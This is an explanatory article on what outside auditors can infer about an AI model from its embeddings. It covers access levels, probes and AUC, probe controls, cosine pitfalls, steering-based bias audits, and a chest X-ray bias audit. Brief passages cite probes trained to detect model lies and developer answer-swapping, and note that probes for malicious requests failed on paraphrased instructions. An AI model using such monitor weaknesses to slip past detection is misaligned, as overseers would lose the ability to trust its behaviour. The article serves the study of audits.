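# What External Auditors Can Learn About an AI Model from Its Embeddings Alone

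## What is embedding access, and how does it differ from other access to a model?

An embedding is a list of numbers that an AI model computes from an input on the way to its answer. A chatbot answering a question or an image model analyzing an X-ray computes many of these lists before it produces an output, and users normally never see them. Embedding access lets someone outside the developer submit inputs and get the lists back. The developer keeps the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that define the model and let anyone who has them run and modify it.

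The person given access to a model is usually an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software that screens job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. If the software selects 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the auditor reports both rates and their ratio, 0.8, and the employer publishes a summary.

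That doesn't require looking inside the software. Audits of the most capable models aim for more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to verify developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Embeddings are one kind of non-public information an auditor could ask for.

### One sentence through a language model

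Given the input "The capital of France is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the next step in the standard design. The model looks up each token's row in a large table of learned numbers. Each token therefore starts as a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that is the same whatever sentence the token appears in.

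Then come the layers. A layer is one round of updating, and it adds two things to the vector at each position. The first, attention, mixes in information from that position and the ones before it, never from later ones. The second, a feed-forward network, works on each position separately. If v(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

u = v(i, l−1) + Attention(v(1, l−1), …, v(i, l−1))

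v(i, l) = u + FeedForward(u)

After enough rounds, the vector at "is" also carries information about "capital" and "France". After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by another learned table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities, and the model uses them to draw the next token, ideally "Paris". That token is added to the input, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

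For a five-token input, a model with 40 layers and 5,000 numbers per vector produces 200 intermediate vectors, or a million numbers. In the broad sense of the word, each of these vectors is an embedding, whichever layer it comes from. Ferrando and colleagues use "embedding" only for the starting vector and call the later ones representations or activations. Other researchers call the later ones hidden states.

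Now cut the model at some layer. Write h for everything up to the cut and g for everything after it, so that the whole model is

f(x) = g(h(x))

If the model is split after layer 24 of 40, h is the starting table and the first 24 layers, and g is the remaining 16 layers, the final table and the softmax. Embedding access gives the auditor the values of h on inputs the auditor picks, but does not give access to g. An auditor who also sees the outputs learns what g produced from those embeddings, but still cannot run g on a different vector.

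### What exactly the auditor receives

The phrase "embedding access" leaves a lot open, and a developer could honour it generously or meanly.

Anyone releasing embeddings has to choose which layer to take them from. In general-purpose language models, some intermediate layer beats the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, according to *Layer by Layer* (2025). Earlier work on networks built for a single task pointed to the last layer instead. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) found that categories became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers, which would make the last layer the natural one to release.

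Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, extended this with more than 144,000 tests on vision and language models. In nine language models, the best layer to read was 50% to 70% of the way through. Where they read within the layer also mattered. At 60% depth, using the vector just before the feed-forward step raised average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the usual final-layer output, while using the layer's ordinary output gained much less. These differences are modest, come from ordinary text classification, and may not carry over to an audit. The right layer also depends on the question. When Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors for lies, the layer nearest the output supplied nearly all the benefit of internal access, whereas a detector for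 swapped answers also gained from the layer nearest the input. An auditor who gets only one layer, chosen by the developer, can't tell whether a weak result reflects the model or the choice of layer.

An embedding can have one vector per token or one for the whole text. Strictly, h(x) is the full set of token vectors, because the later layers draw on all of them, but many researchers average them into one. Odonnat and colleagues average over the text's tokens, leaving out the special markers, while Goyal and colleagues average over the tokens of the model's reply. Averaging saves space and gives texts of different lengths a common format, but it dilutes information found in only a few tokens. If only three tokens in a 200-token reply are informative, they contribute 1.5% of the average.

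Who picks the inputs may matter more than either. Under the definition above, the auditor picks them. A developer might prefer to send a file of vectors computed on its own examples, but then the auditor can study only the situations the developer thought to include. Cen and Alur say that one of the main advantages of letting auditors submit their own queries is that they can test situations that have not yet arisen.

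A developer could remove information from embeddings before giving them to an auditor by rounding, shortening or rescaling them. Commercial embedding services already offer several levels of precision. Anthropic's *Embeddings* guide lists the options for vectors from another company, Voyage AI: 32 bits per number, 8 bits, or a single bit that records only whether the number is above zero. In the guide's example of one-bit rounding, 0.0003 and 0.0399 both become 1, so a difference of more than a hundredfold is lost. Customers can also ask for 256 numbers instead of 1,024, and the service scales every vector to length 1, which erases any information in its original length.

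The last choice is whether the auditor also receives the model's outputs. Embeddings alone show what information is present at the point in the model where they are taken, but not what the model did next. An auditor who also has the outputs can compare the two, for example to look for replies that deny something the embeddings encode.

In a chat model, the reply has embeddings as well as the prompt. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, whether the model wrote that text or a person typed it. Goyal and colleagues relied on this when they ran finished conversations through the models again and collected the vectors for the replies. An auditor without access to outputs could do the same with replies written by a person, but would not know which reply the model would have given.

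### Embeddings as a by-product and as the product

OpenAI already sells embeddings to the public through models separate from its chat models. These models return one vector of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers for a whole text. At the cheaper rate, a dollar covers about 62,500 pages. Customers use the vectors to search, group similar texts and spot outliers, since a small distance between two vectors suggests related content.

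An auditor cannot study a chatbot this way, because the vectors come from a different model with different weights and so are no evidence about the chat model. Anthropic has no embedding model of its own and points customers to Voyage AI, so in its case the vectors also come from a different company.

Google's embedding service uses a modified version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Gemini's weights, as Google had for the earlier version in *Gemini Embedding* (2025). They made attention run in both directions, so a token's vector also depends on later words. The model averages the token vectors and passes the result through a new final step, whose weights were initially random, to get 3,072 values. Further training pulled matching pairs, such as a question and the document that answers it, towards each other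 and pushed mismatched pairs apart. Because of these changes, a bias in the embeddings would be a reason to check the chat model for the same bias, but wouldn't show that the chat model has it.

A chat model produces embeddings as a by-product of generating replies, but in other systems the embedding is the main product. A face recognition system turns two photographs into vectors and reports a match if the vectors are close enough. The example search engine in Anthropic's guide converts six documents and a question about the date of an Apple conference call into vectors, then returns the document whose vector is nearest the question's. Many medical image encoders also supply vectors, and a hospital or researcher then trains a small classifier on them.

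In the notation above, such a developer sells h, and the customer supplies g. Embedding access to this kind of product is access to its output. If a face recognition system's vectors put photographs of different people too close together for one ethnic group, the auditor has found a fault in the product. An odd pattern in a chat model's embeddings, by contrast, may not affect its replies.

### Black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

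The usual terms for types of access to a model come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and added the category of outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Everything inside the model |
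| Embeddings only | Vectors for inputs of the auditor's choice | Outputs, and everything after the cut |
| Grey-box, in the form of embeddings with outputs | Both of the above | Weights, gradients, any change to the model |
| White-box | Weights, embeddings, gradients, fine-tuning | Training data and company records |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs, staff | The model itself, unless the developer grants that separately |

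Casper and colleagues give "inner neuron activations" as an example of grey-box information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also classify observing activations as grey-box, but they classify being able to change them as well as white-box. The two groups disagree, however, about fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box and Casper and colleagues count as white-box.

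Access to embeddings without outputs doesn't fit neatly into the usual levels of access. Grey-box access normally means black-box access plus something extra, but an auditor with only embeddings lacks the outputs that black-box access provides. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. In this comparison, an auditor with only embeddings could read a sensor in the engine but would not see where the car went.

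An auditor who has both a model's embeddings and its outputs still lacks four things. The first is gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a number in the model's computation changed slightly. Auditors use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail.

An auditor with only embedding access also can't steer the model, which means adding a vector to h(x) while the model runs and observing how g's output changes. Steering is the direct way to test whether the model uses a piece of information, but it requires control over the computation.

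Third, embedding access does not let auditors fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Casper and colleagues value fine-tuning because it can bring back harmful abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed.

The fourth is the training data, which is outside-the-box material that an auditor would not get even with access to the weights. Researchers found child-abuse content in widely used training sets by examining the sets directly, and an auditor could not have discovered this from the embeddings of their own inputs.

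A developer can give auditors white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an interface that lets auditors run any operation they like on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. How much access audits need is disputed.

### Probes and AUC

A million numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so the auditor needs a tool to read them. The commonest one is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from embeddings. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot's embeddings register that a user is a child. The auditor writes 1,000 messages, half of which make clear that the writer is under 13, submits them all, and labels each returned vector "child" or "adult". A linear probe then looks for one weight per number in the vector, plus a constant b, so that

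score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes out high for children and low for adults. Shrink the embedding to two numbers, (2, −1), and let training settle on weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 82% that the writer is a child. The weights in this sum belong to the auditor's probe; the chatbot's own weights never come into it. A probe can also be a small neural network, which picks up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

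The auditor trains the probe on part of the messages, perhaps 700, and scores it on the rest, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Goyal and colleagues had 6 to 12 conversations about each of about 450 statements, and they kept all the conversations about a statement on the same side of the split so that no probe could succeed in the test by recognising a statement from its training. A good score means that the property can be recovered from the embedding, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not show that the model depends on the property.

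Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if a probe scores three messages from children at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three from adults at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the child's message scores higher in seven of the nine child-adult pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. When the probes had only the model's yes-or-no predictions, their AUC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or computing power.

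The AUC doesn't account for how rare positive cases are, which is a serious limitation for audits. A lie detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies would have a very high AUC. But if only 10 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms.

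## What does it mean when a concept can be read from an embedding?

If a probe distinguishes children's messages from adults' with an AUC of 0.95, the embeddings of the two sets of messages differ in some way. An auditor will usually also want to claim that the chatbot represents the user's age and that age affects its replies. The auditor would need to check the probe to support the first claim, and would need evidence beyond the embeddings to support the second.

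### Building a concept probe

The method comes from work on image models. To find a direction for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) took pictures of striped things and random pictures, ran both through the model up to a chosen layer, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. Their paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, calls the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

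The same steps work for text. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the auditor has four labelled messages to train on. The two from children have embeddings (3, 2) and (5, 4), and the two from adults have embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 4).

The simplest method is to subtract one group's average from the other's. The children average (4, 3) and the adults (2, 3), so the difference of means is (2, 0), and the probe uses only the first number. This fails even on the training data, where one child and one adult both have 3 as their first number. It fails because the two numbers rise and fall together within each group, perhaps because longer messages increase both. Logistic regression, which fits the weights that best separate the groups, would give the direction (1, −1), the first number minus the second. Both children then score 1 and both adults −1.

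Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a formula that covers both answers:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages, Σ describes how the numbers vary within a group, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how much to ignore that variation. In the example, w points along (1 + λ, −1). When λ is close to zero, w points in the direction given by logistic regression, and when λ is very large, it points along the difference of means.

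The auditor then tries both directions on six new messages.

| Writer | Embedding | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | (6, 4) | 6 | 2 |
| Child | (2.5, 2) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Child | (4, 4.5) | 4 | −0.5 |
| Adult | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| Adult | (5, 5.2) | 5 | −0.2 |
| Adult | (1, 3) | 1 | −2 |

The difference of means ranks seven of the nine child-adult pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.78. The other direction gets eight right, for an AUC of 0.89.

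### Checks on a probe

A probe can do well because it has learned the task by itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using embeddings from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. No model could have learned those labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

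A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise nearly anything, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity, which was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network.

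Assigning each word a random label makes an odd control, though. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes, and *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control a pure test of memorization. Researchers can instead design a control to test for a specific shortcut they suspect the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC margin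 of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

Comparing a probe with one trained on shuffled labels doesn't show whether the concept was already obvious from the words. To check that, the auditor trains a simple classifier on the raw text, typically one that weighs how often each word appears, and compares its accuracy with the probe's. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports both comparisons for a probe that sorted descriptions into ten emotions. Guessing gets 10.0%, a probe trained on shuffled labels 10.6%, the word-frequency classifier 54.6% and the real probe 63.6%. Word frequencies account for 44 of the 53 points between the shuffled-label probe and the real one, and the model's own processing adds the other nine.

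Under the strict rule in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe is evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier given only the text and always guessing the most common label. Many probes meet this standard. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes identified the required capability for 79% of queries with deliberately misleading wording, against about 62% for classifiers given only the text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the AUC for sentiment was 0.97 with embeddings and 0.83 with word frequencies, which are little help with phrases like "not bad". A word-frequency classifier also did significantly worse than the probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

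A model may represent a concept even if the probe for it fails this test. If every child in the auditor's data writes "I'm nine", a word counter will do as well as the probe. The chatbot may still represent the user as a child, but the auditor has learned nothing from the embeddings that wasn't already in the message.

Finally, a probe can be tested on text from a different source or on reworded messages. This is a harder test than using held-out messages, which usually come from the same source as the training messages and have the same quirks. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests did not generalise in tests that included paraphrased instructions. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) reports AUCs near 1.0 on sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where most sentences mention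 no demographic group.

### Similarity scores and arbitrary scaling

An auditor might compare embeddings directly, without using labels. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If two loan applicants who differ only in gender get nearly identical vectors, the model may still treat them differently.

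The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine of 0.10. This change need not affect the model's answers. Suppose the next layer computes 3 times the first number plus 2 times the second, which gives 3 and 5 for the original vectors. If the developer changes the 2 to 0.2, the stretched vectors also give 3 and 5.

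The same trick works with any change that a matrix can reverse. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes it as

h′ = Dh and W′ = WD⁻¹, so that W′h′ = Wh

where D is the change and W holds the next layer's weights. Cain applied such changes to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine between two images' embeddings moved by 0.13 on average, and roughly two of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed.

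This affects probes less. Logistic regression can shrink its weight on a stretched coordinate, as the next layer does, so its AUC barely changes unless the auditor penalises large weights heavily. The difference of means cannot compensate for the stretching.

In language models, normalisation layers rule out most of these changes. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its numbers before the next step uses it. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged but turns the stretched version, (1, 10), into about (0.14, 1.41). Dividing the second number by 10 then gives (0.14, 0.14), which is seven times too small. Stretching doesn't change (1, 0), so that input needs no correction. No fixed set of weights can be right for both inputs, so the model's answers would change.

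Rotations are still possible because they don't change a vector's length. *SliceGPT* (2024), for example, rotates the vectors before RMSNorm and rotates them back afterwards, without changing what the network computes. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Developers can fold these scales into the next layer's weights, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and then any rotation is allowed. If the scales stay where they are and all differ, the only rotations or reflections allowed are those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). None of these rotations or reflections changes the cosines between vectors.

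LayerNorm, another common type, is less helpful because it first subtracts the average of a vector's numbers. Adding 5 to every coordinate would therefore not change the model's output, but it would turn (1, 0) and (1, 1) into (6, 5) and (6, 6) and raise their cosine from 0.71 to nearly 1. Neither type helps with vectors taken from between two plain linear steps, or from an image encoder whose customers attach a linear classifier directly.

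For systems that sell embeddings as the product, what a readable concept means depends on how the developer trained the embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, and warned against using them blindly. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the problem disappears if training holds every vector at length 1, as common face recognition methods do. Scaling vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because training has already stretched some dimensions and changed the angles between vectors.

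Cosines can mislead even where they aren't arbitrary. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five coordinates produced nearly all the variation in cosine similarity in the later layers of several older language models. An auditor can guard against this, and against arbitrary stretching, by rescaling the embeddings to vary equally in every direction before computing cosines. Cain describes this rescaling as one way of fixing the coordinates.

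### Two models with the same embeddings

Even if the probe passes every check and the embeddings do encode the user's age, the auditor still can't tell whether age affects the model's replies.

Two chatbots, Model A and Model B, could share the same h, the part of the model before the cut, and differ only in g, the part after it. For each message, h computes an embedding (r, c), where r is how risky the request is and c is 1 if the user is a child and 0 if the user is an adult. Model A refuses if r is above 5, and Model B refuses if r + 2c is above 5. When a child sends a request with r = 4, both models compute the embedding (4, 1), but Model A answers because r is 4, while Model B refuses because r + 2c is 6.

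An age probe would be perfectly accurate on both models. More messages or a better probe won't distinguish them, because every message produces the same vector in both. Anything an auditor concludes from the embeddings alone about whether age matters must be wrong for one of the two.

This happens in practice when several hospitals buy the same image encoder and each trains its own classifier on the vectors, so that their models share h and differ in g. A single model can also carry information it doesn't need, either because the information is left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests, or because it was encoded along with something useful. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as tense, with models whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both.

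A model may still use a concept that a probe can't find. If two inputs produce exactly the same h, then g has to treat them the same, but embeddings rarely lose information so completely. A failed linear probe shows only that no weighted sum of the values in h recovers the concept. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for the objects strongly influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the object vectors, but those vectors no longer affected the answer.

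An auditor who also sees the model's replies can send the same request twice, once as a child and once as an adult, and will soon find that Model B treats them differently. This is an ordinary black-box test, but embeddings can improve it by confirming that the two versions differ in c and not in r. The auditor still can't test combinations of c and r that no message produces. If children in the test data always ask for riskier things, r and c rise together, and a refusal could be due to either. To separate them, the auditor needs a message whose embedding has high c and low r.

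### When g is nearly linear

The last layer is an exception, because g there consists of little more than a normalisation step, a table of weights and the softmax. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is then a weighted sum of the entries in the normalised embedding. If the outputs include probabilities, an auditor can estimate those weights by regression. For embeddings of 5,000 numbers, about 5,000 varied inputs would be enough in principle. The auditor then knows how the last step responds to any direction, without needing access to the model itself.

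The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes, so the choice of direction affects the result. In the first example, the average child was at (4, 3) and the average adult at (2, 3). Suppose the last step's weights for refusing are (1, 1), so the average child scores 7 and the average adult 5. Multiplying these weights by the better probe's direction, (1, −1), gives 1 − 1 = 0, as if age made no difference. Multiplying them by the difference of means, (2, 0), gives the correct gap of 2.

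Even a correct finding that age has zero effect at the last layer would not show that the model ignores age. An earlier layer may already have turned "child" into "refuse", leaving no sign of age for the last step to respond to.

### Do models use what probes find?

Most methods for answering this require running g on altered embeddings, or at least taking its gradients. Kim and colleagues' method includes such a test. For each zebra picture, they calculated whether a tiny step in the "striped" direction would raise the model's score for "zebra", and they reported the share of zebra pictures for which it did. Since even a random set of pictures yields some direction, they typically repeated the training 500 times with different random pictures and rejected concepts whose results weren't consistent. An auditor with access only to embeddings can find the "striped" direction, but can't calculate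 how a step in that direction would change the "zebra" score.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted the concept instead. They trained a linear probe on embeddings from BERT, an early language model, removed the direction it found, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common label. Then they had the rest of BERT predict words from the altered embeddings. Removing part-of-speech information took out 264 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing 264 random directions cut it only to 90%, so BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. Probes could also easily read where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property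 reduced word-prediction accuracy.

Many researchers use a shorter version, in which they delete only a single probe's direction and take an unchanged output as a sign that the model doesn't use the concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why this can fail with an embedding that contains the same fact twice, h = (y, y). If only the first copy is deleted, the model can still use the second. In Jiang's experiments on small models, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy after every such deletion. In two pretrained models where the concept had looked unused, removing it more thoroughly lowered relative accuracy by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

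This casts some doubt on other negative results. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), tiny models trained on nested brackets encoded the depth of nesting, but deleting the directions aligned with the probes had almost no effect. The models may not have used depth, or a second copy of the depth information may have survived the deletion.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides other recent evidence, which doesn't depend on complete deletion. The study split embeddings from Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler features and examined which ones a probe for truth relied on. Of the 100 features that counted most in the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with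 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe had picked up some features that affected the answer, but most of the features it relied on had little effect.

A direction that strongly affects a model's behaviour can be a poor way to detect a concept. In one experiment in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a direction with a very strong effect on behaviour distinguished two kinds of task only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Sadeghi and Becker compared detecting a concept with steering it in three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

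Still, many probed concepts do affect behaviour. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B along a direction for correct answers changed its results by 9.1 percentage points, while a random vector changed them by 0.8 points in the opposite direction. Five more models also showed effects specific to the learned direction. A probe's success is a good reason to test whether a concept affects behaviour, but it does not reliably predict the result.

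### An audit that changes the embeddings

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, used this kind of intervention to audit models for bias in four simulated decision tasks. In the judicial task, a model decides whether to convict a defendant, or whether to impose a life or death sentence, based only on something the defendant said in either African American Language or White Mainstream English. In the others, it rates 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset as good or bad credit risks, decides on university applications, and answers medical exam questions about patients of different genders and ethnicities. They tested three general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion weights and several specialised ones.

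For their black-box test, they changed the gender, ethnicity, first name or dialect in the prompt and compared the average results. For the white-box test, they made any explicit mention of gender or race neutral and changed the embedding instead:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

Here v is a vector for the concept, taken from separate texts, v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average embedding of neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender or race signal already in the input. Adding λv puts a chosen amount back, with λ ranging from −1 (masculine, for example) to 1 (feminine). The rest of the model then runs on h′, and the slope of its output against λ measures bias. When the two chatbots above are steered this way, with c as the concept, Model A's refusal score stays flat as λ increases while Model B's rises by 2 for each unit, a difference that no analysis of embeddings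 could reveal.

On admissions and medicine, both tests found little bias in most models. On credit, the black-box test found a gap of only 0.7 percentage points between men and women in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas steering gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men more likely to get a bad rating. These figures aren't on the same scale, because the first is a gap between groups and the second is a change per unit of λ. Cyberey and colleagues also ran a better black-box test, which used first names instead of stating the applicant's gender. With names used almost only by men or almost only by women, the gap grew to 4.3 points. This supports the steering result, but it also means that black-box access was enough to find this bias once the auditors knew where to look.

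The judicial task is harder to interpret. The table gives the bias in convictions, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Black-box, dialect | Black-box, race stated | Steering, vector from dialect texts | Steering, vector from texts on racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
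| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues correctly stress that steering is more consistent, because both vectors give the same sign in every model, while the black-box results vary widely with the wording. But for three of the four models, both black-box tests point in the opposite direction from steering, and the check with names covered only credit. Steering could be consistent and still measure something other than race, or the effect of internal states that no real defendant's words would produce. On the credit task, they tested for side effects and found that steering barely changed how much the model relied on other facts, such as credit history, but the judicial result has no such support from outside the model.

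An auditor with embeddings and outputs could carry out the first half of this method, computing v. Cyberey and colleagues weight the embeddings by the model's output probabilities, but a plain difference of means would need only the embeddings. The second half requires running the model's remaining layers on h′, which embedding access doesn't allow but a de facto white-box interface would.

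## Can embeddings show that a model treats groups of people differently?

When embeddings are the product, they can show that a model treats groups of people differently. CXR Foundation, a Google model for chest X-rays, was such a product. Google kept the weights and offered an interface that took an image and returned only its embedding. Hospitals and researchers could then train their own small classifiers on the embeddings to detect particular diseases.

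*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of the model under this restriction. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published it in September 2023, and AuntMinnie summarised it for the radiology trade in *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*. The auditors used 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset from the United States. White patients account for 78% of the images, Asian patients for 15% and Black patients for 7%. Their baseline was DenseNet-121, a standard image network trained to detect disease on the CheXpert training images.

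### Testing the features

An embedding has too many numbers to compare one by one, so Glocker and colleagues began with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Each X-ray gets a score along each of these directions, which are called components.

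Glocker and colleagues then compared groups with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of women and 40% of men score below zero on a component, the gap at zero is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, a largest gap of about 6 points is significant at the 5% level, before any correction for running many tests. The researchers applied such a correction and also resampled the test images so that they would not mistake differences in age or disease frequency for differences between races or sexes.

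The table counts the significant differences on the first three components.

| Groups compared | CXR Foundation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Asian and Black patients | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| White and Asian patients | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Black and White patients | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

They concentrated on these three components because they also separated X-rays with no abnormality from X-rays showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). On the fourth component, all four comparisons were significant for Google's CXR Foundation and none were for the baseline. The first three components cover only about 33% of the variation in CXR Foundation's features and 48% in the baseline's, so the headline count leaves out most of what CXR Foundation encodes.

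### Training classifiers on the features

In the second half of the audit, Glocker and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's features, as a customer would. They used 76,205 X-rays to train a linear classifier and two neural networks, one with three hidden layers and one with five. They then tested the classifiers on 38,240 other X-rays, setting each classifier's threshold so that 20% of all patients without a given label would wrongly receive it. Their main measure was Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

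On the label "no finding", which means a normal X-ray, J for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below the classifier's average across groups. The three-layer network, for example, recognised 83% of men's normal X-rays but 74% of women's, and it wrongly labelled 20% of abnormal X-rays as normal for both sexes. J was therefore 0.63 for men and 0.54 for women. The extra errors for women were normal X-rays labelled as abnormal.

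For pleural effusion, J for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below average. These percentages are relative, so a J of 0.54 against an average of 0.60 would be 10% below. The ranges are narrow even though the three classifiers differ greatly in complexity, which suggests that the gaps don't come from using one particular classifier.

The gaps look smaller when measured by AUC. On "no finding", the three-layer network had an AUC of 0.85 for women and 0.87 for men, and the baseline had the same two-point difference, with 0.87 and 0.89. But at its chosen threshold, the baseline recognised 78% of women's normal X-rays and 82% of men's, a gap of four points, compared with nine for the three-layer network. The network's additional disparity on this label therefore appears at the chosen threshold and hardly at all in how well it ranks patients overall. The disparity matters because a hospital has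 to choose some threshold, but a different threshold could change its size.

### What the feature tests could not show

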